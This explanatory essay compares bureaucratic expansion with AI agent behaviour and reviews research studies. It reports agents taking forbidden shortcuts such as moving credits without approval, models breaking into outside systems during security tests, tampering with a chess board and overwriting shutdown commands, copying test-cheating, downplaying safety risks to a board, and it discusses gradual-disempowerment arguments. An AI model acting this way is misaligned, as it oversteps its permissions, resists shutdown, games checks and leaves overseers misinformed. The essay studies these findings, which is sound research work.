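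An organization also keeps what it gains, because last year's budget is the starting point for the next request. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools) may lose its access when the task ends. In that case, a habit of taking a little extra would compound as a budget does only if the agent saved something for later or people gave successful agents lasting permissions.

A department has to ask the council for money, and the council can refuse. An AI agent with the right password may be able to move the money itself, so nobody has a chance to refuse. But software can check every action an agent tries to take, while no council could check everything a department does.

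Developers can revise a model faster than Congress usually revises a budget law, since they do not need to pass a bill. Until they revise it, the stored behaviour stays in place and can do harm quickly. A rule that adds one percent a year takes about seventy years to double a budget. An agent that added one percent to its computing time every hour would double it in about three days if nothing stopped it.

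### Are corporations already superintelligent?

Some people go further and call large companies superintelligences, because they can do things that no individual could. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against this comparison in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. A company greatly outperforms its best employee only when it can divide the work. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one engineer could, but in 2010 a company of Microsoft's size could have played Go only slightly better than its strongest player.

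A company also cannot think faster than its staff and rarely tries to improve how it thinks. A superintelligent AI could run much faster, rewrite its own algorithms and work with copies of itself that cooperate perfectly.

Companies pursue survival and resources only some of the time. Arbital's entry observes that their executives sometimes seem lazy in the face of competition, which fits the preference for a quiet life that Bertrand and Mullainathan found. Employees want different things, and there are limits to what they will do to save the firm. Rivals, governments and trading partners are as capable as the company. An executive who commits a crime for the company risks personal punishment, while much of the benefit goes to others.

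Differences in intelligence, speed and unity of purpose are good reasons not to predict a superintelligence's behaviour from a corporation's. They matter less for a claim about habits, because a spreadsheet can raise a budget without any of these qualities.

Some of the differences between organizations and AI systems affect habits. Fear of punishment can stop an official from following a rule too far, but an AI system has no career or freedom to lose. Carlsmith adds that human abilities and values limit what companies do. But a single AI agent also lacks some of the reasons that organizations grow, since it doesn't compete for promotion or have middle managers to promote.

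### AI agents that exceeded their permissions

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found no public examples of AI systems seeking power against their designers' wishes. Researchers have since reported behaviour that comes closer. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes agents that sometimes tampered with the board when playing a strong chess program, especially when told they could not win by normal play. In another experiment, models working on mathematics problems sometimes overwrote a command that would have shut them down. Neither result shows an agent building up resources, and a later analysis attributed much of the resistance to shutdown to ambiguous instructions.

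*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven realistic computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service was short of money, and the agent could request an extension or take credits from another team without the required approval. Overall, the agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of these runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut.

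The researchers ran each task in eight versions, with 210 runs of each version:

| Version | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Same, with monitoring | 6 |
| Same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| Same, with critical stakes in existential terms | 3 |
| Rules vague | 14 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
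| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The agents mostly took the shortcut when it would help, and raising the stakes made almost no difference. A simple habit of grabbing resources would have shown up even when the shortcut was useless, so the pattern looks more like planning. But a more specific stored rule, such as "if the official route fails, use any tool that works", would produce similar results. A closer review confirmed 83 cases, and in 74 of them the agent had tried the official route first. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users.

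The agents' behavior also seems aimed more at finishing the task than at holding resources. In one blocked version of the budget task, an agent broke a rule by moving 500 credits, but that was exactly the amount it was short. A department that pads its requests would have taken more. The transfer is therefore a doubtful example of power-seeking.

### Anthropic's security tests

More serious cases came from the AI company Anthropic, whose Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' computer systems during security tests. The models were instructed to break into a fictional target and told they had no internet access, but an error had left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) judged the cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorized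 actions in a separate British government test that deliberately included internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident and revised its July judgement. Anthropic found that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, but found no sign that they had pursued goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide their actions.

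The July account had relied partly on the models' own reasoning, in which Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized evidence of real systems in only about 1 percent of its steps. A model's explanation of its actions is therefore weak evidence of why it took them, and the same may be true of an official's explanation.

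### Can the evidence separate habit from plan?

Anthropic also replayed parts of the incidents with small changes. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when its next step came immediately after a reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch, but only 40 percent of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". A planner who had accepted the limit would presumably remember it for three turns, so the result suggests that the model kept going partly because it was already going.

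Yet Mythos 5 tried one way after another around each obstacle, which a fixed sequence of actions could not do. It also responded to some new facts. When told unambiguously that a system was on the real internet, it always stopped pursuing its original route, though in 22 percent of the replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The model may have used direct optimization to get around each obstacle, while its persistence was amortized.

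Models behaved very differently when they had an approved way to fail. Anthropic replayed the incident in which an unreleased research model's assigned target had gone offline. When the instructions let the model end an impossible task without penalty, it did so within four turns every time. In a small follow-up to *Instrumental Choices*, the two Gemini models took the forbidden shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Giving them a way to report the problem cut this to four, as did reminding them of the policy. An agent seeking power would have had less reason to stop, so these results are more consistent with a trained habit of finishing the task than with a drive for power. They do not rule out a planner that cared only about the task.

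To identify a habit with confidence, researchers would also have to trace it to the training that produced it. Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and milder forms of it did not become more common as training went on. But Anthropic did show that training can produce such behaviour. Researchers trained a version of another model on tasks that rewarded cheating, then put it in a simulation of a cyberattack that OpenAI's models had carried out. That version carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

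Anthropic had also developed impossible training tasks that rewarded a model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these tasks and another with none. Employees found the second version much more usable, and the company chose it. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning (lower is better), compared with 4.1 for the chosen version. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. Nobody had wanted a more reckless model, but the version people preferred seems to have been more reckless.

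## What changes when an organization is made of AI agents?

Developers increasingly have several AI agents work together in separate roles, such as manager, analyst or programmer. These agents do not compete for promotion or resent one another's pay. If the group still behaves like a human organization, the cause is probably how it divides, records and rewards work. Its goals also come from outside the group. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, note that managers set a company's goals, while a user or provider sets those of a group of agents.

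### Groups of agents and single agents

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (April 2026), Shen, Zhu and colleagues compared groups of agents with single agents running on the same model. To make the comparison fairer, they gave each single agent a list of the group's roles and asked it to imagine the members' discussion before it answered.

Ten of the twelve tasks came from a fictional consultancy. The researchers based them on large enforcement actions by ten US federal agencies, so each problem had a profitable solution that a regulator had alleged to be illegal. One client was a regional bank that wanted more customers and higher profits. The lender Countrywide Financial had pursued the same goal through discriminatory lending, which led to a $335 million settlement. The agents in a group exchanged emails, and one of them wrote the proposal.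 AI graders scored the proposal's business value with a rubric from consulting competitions, and its ethics with principles from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models.

The other two tasks were software projects whose results a program could measure. In one, agents built a news recommendation system for a site where false stories attracted more views. In the other, they wrote a policy for treating hospital patients who might have sepsis. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

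The table gives the difference in scores between groups and single agents, on scales from 0 to 1. A positive number means the groups scored higher.

| Task | Business, Claude Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Claude Opus 4.1 | Business, Claude Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
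| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

Groups of Opus 4.1 agents did better business and behaved less ethically than single agents on all three kinds of task. Single agents refused the consultancy work more often, and refusals received a perfect ethics score, but this explains only about 22 percent of the ethics gap. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from groups also rated the groups' proposals less ethical, with an average of 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

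The transcripts suggest how this happened. A manager agent divided the work, and an agent assigned only financial projections did not consider whom the plan might hurt. Agents with broader roles did object, but their colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software project, an agent that had written a balanced ranking method approved a colleague's plan to recommend as much misinformation as possible. Simon regarded the division of work among specialists as a way to cope with problems too large for one mind, but in these groups it also led agents to overlook harm to others, which none of them had been assigned to consider.

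Shen and colleagues then sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, arranged in hierarchies, hubs with spokes, flat groups or at random. The arrangement made little difference, although hierarchies and hubs scored slightly lower on both business and ethics. Consultancies where more agents were told to ignore ethics scored lower on ethics and higher on business.

The gap depends heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a similar gap, but OpenAI's models did not do so consistently. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics whether it worked alone or in a group. Groups running on GPT-5-Mini were less effective than a single agent because they often failed at basic coordination, such as sending an email in the right format. Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap on two kinds of task but left it unchanged on the third, so better training of individual agents can narrow the gap but does not reliably close it.

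All of this concerns misconduct rather than expansion. The bank's proposal might have helped the bank grow, but the client had asked for growth, and the agents gained no money or authority of their own.

### How cheating spreads

Colleagues influenced the agents in these groups, but the experiments did not isolate that influence. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) isolated it in 17 experiments, with designs and predictions fixed in advance. The study included 20,111 agents from six commercial models, but about four fifths ran on one, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

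Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Its instructions were not to use tricks to pass the test, and to stop and explain why if it could not finish the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the test required.

When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, which marked any code that passed the tests as accepted. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Among other models, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

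A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no example to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. When agents working alone received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it.

An accepted cheat might spread because it looks permitted or because it demonstrates a method that works, and the evidence supports both explanations. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so permission matters. But after an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it arrived before the system had accepted the cheat. With the warning, 20 percent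 of agents copied an unlabelled cheat and 82 percent copied an accepted one.

This resembles what Levitt and March called superstitious learning. The team judged success by a faulty test, and everyone else learned from the record of whatever passed it. The method could spread without anyone deciding that it was worth copying, whereas a franchise's headquarters makes that decision when it opens another outlet.

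Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents. In each network, one planted agent always cheated, and every agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 percent after three rounds.

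The habit did not last, however. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. In a separate experiment, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem within the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39 percent against 32 percent. Human card players, by contrast, often kept their first strategy through 27 new hands. The models never changed during Vaid's experiments, so the habit existed mainly in the conversation and the shared record. A company that trained its next model on accepted work might make the habit permanent, but Vaid did not test this.

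Cheating on a test is not resource-seeking, because it gets an agent a pass mark but no extra money, computing time or access. A habit of taking such things might spread in the same way if an automatic check accepted it, and one real incident hints at this. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes from an investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. One agent recognized that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Breaking into outside systems extends an agent's control beyond its task. But, as in Anthropic's security tests, the agent's stated reason may not be the real one.

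### An instruction to maximize profit

Agents can also get a standing rule from whoever writes their instructions. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, September 2026) tested the effect of telling an AI system that its primary objective was to maximize a company's profitability. The system acted as a financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products and reviewed one document at a time. Each document contained an ambiguous sign of danger and a reassuring comment from one of the company's experts. In one, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the total was still below the company's threshold for telling the board.

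Across 3,600 trials with eight models, the profit instruction raised the share of judgements that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points, and the share that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4 to 60.5 percent. The instruction did not tell the system to play down risks, and it warned against both missing serious problems and reporting trivial ones. The models almost always acknowledged the danger in their reasoning, with or without the instruction, but those given the instruction more often used profit as a reason to dismiss it.

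Three of the models, from Alibaba, Google and Anthropic, barely changed their behavior. The most susceptible, OpenAI's o4-mini, dismissed the risk about 21 percentage points more often. When the danger was obvious, every model reported it regardless of its instructions.

In further tests on four models, So found that telling them to maximize growth or efficiency increased dismissals by 9.7 points, slightly more than profit did (8.3), while an equally forceful safety objective had almost no effect. If the models were only following instructions, So argues, the safety objective should have made them more cautious. This inference is shaky because, under the company policies in every version, worrying safety trends were already supposed to go to the board, so the safety objective may have added little.

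Even the "maximize growth" result is about misconduct, because So's study measured what the agents reported to the board and did not give them a chance to enlarge the company. But a board that hears less about danger is in much the same position as Niskanen's sponsor, which does not know what its bureau's work costs. Unlike Niskanen's official, who benefits from the sponsor's ignorance, So's agents told the board less for the sake of a company whose profits they would never share.

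### Taking resources and growing

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) comes closer to studying expansion, because the agents in its game draw on a shared pool of resources and some have more power than others. In one version, the dominant agent took only slightly more than its subordinates, and the pool lasted. In a version with misrepresentation, the amounts agents took fluctuated and the pool became unstable. These patterns exclude groups that collapsed before the final round. In the less stable version, the dominant agent's behaviour often caused a collapse, even though the models could reason accurately about each part of the game.

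Agents can also be bad at securing resources their task requires. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) put 11 models in charge of a simulated company's finances. Only 16 percent of the trials lasted to the end, and five models never completed one. One model that did, Qwen3.5-9B, kept raising money after the sixtieth month, which carried the company through a bad period and let it keep growing. A habit of accumulating money would have helped in this simulation, but most of the models did not have a useful one. The study dates from March 2026, and newer models may do better.

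If AI organizations do learn to grow, they could avoid part of Penrose's limit. Xian and colleagues say large firms become less efficient partly because good managers can't be replicated, but a developer can copy an AI manager together with its notes. Coordinating the copies still takes work, though. Sixteen agents that can all write to one another form 120 pairs, and 256 form 32,640. Vaid's networks had only 768 links because each agent saw six neighbours.

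### When organizations no longer need people

These experiments involve agents working for someone else. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, considers what would happen to whole societies. It argues that states and companies serve people partly because they need them. A company cannot operate without workers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems do this work instead, the organizations lose a reason to look after people, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

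Suppose a city gets $80 million of its $100 million revenue from taxes on residents' wages. If bad schools drive away residents who earn a tenth of those wages, the city loses $8 million. If automated companies later provide $90 million of the revenue and wage taxes provide $10 million, losing the same share of wages costs the city $1 million. The council may still care about schools, but it has much less financial reason to.

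Staff also restrain an organization by refusing orders or telling outsiders about them. A government that wants to evict thousands of families needs police officers who are willing to do it. Automated enforcement would remove that restraint without anyone planning to remove it.

Competition could speed up the process. Suppose one company lets AI systems make all its decisions and grows by 12 percent a year, while a rival of the same size waits for people to approve decisions and grows by 10 percent. After twenty years, the first company has about 59 percent of their combined capital. This is expansion by selection, and it would reduce people's influence even if neither company set out to do so. But the slower company has also grown almost sevenfold. Competition would force its owners to give up control only if the gap in growth rates were much larger or customers abandoned slower firms.

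Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include the feedback that makes each loss of influence lead to another, but leave out the resistance that would slow or reverse the process. People who lose their jobs may organize, and governments may restrict the technology. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gave a historical reply in an interview with Robert Wiblin. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings once had absolute power but became figureheads. The kings' example partly supports Jedlička, however, since Parliament executed one English king and drove out another.

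Tom Davidson raises a different objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that people could lose power without any AI system seeking it, but argues that the convincing versions of this scenario depend either on misaligned AI or on a few people gaining power over the rest. If AI systems really served a company's shareholders, the shareholders could ask them whether a new arrangement would leave shareholders powerless, and reject it if so. A reader who commented on *Gradual Disempowerment* likewise expected power to pass to some group of humans or to plainly misaligned AI, rather than away from everyone.

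Duvenaud replies that even giving each person a perfectly loyal AI representative might not solve problems that require collective action. In the example of the two companies, both sets of owners might prefer to keep people in charge, but neither wants to be the only one to grow more slowly. Loyal representatives could negotiate an agreement for the owners, perhaps better than people can, but they would still need a way to enforce it.

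Another common answer is that people will own the companies, or that governments will tax them and share out the money. Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* objects that such answers shift the burden of protecting people onto another system. Ownership matters only while the state enforces property rights, and by then the state may need its citizens less. But owners already depend on the state, so Kulveit needs to show that automation would make the state less willing to protect them.

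The argument is more directly about power than the experiments are, but it rests mostly on reasoning and historical comparison. Shen and colleagues found support for one of its premises, that an organization can behave badly even when its members behave well, but they measured ethics rather than people's influence.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), dependence on AI makes people's loss of influence permanent only if they have also lost every realistic means of getting it back. A city that hands permit processing to AI agents can take the work back as long as the council can overrule the agents and former clerks remember the procedure. After the agents have done the work for ten years, the council might still have legal authority over permits but have nobody left who could process one.
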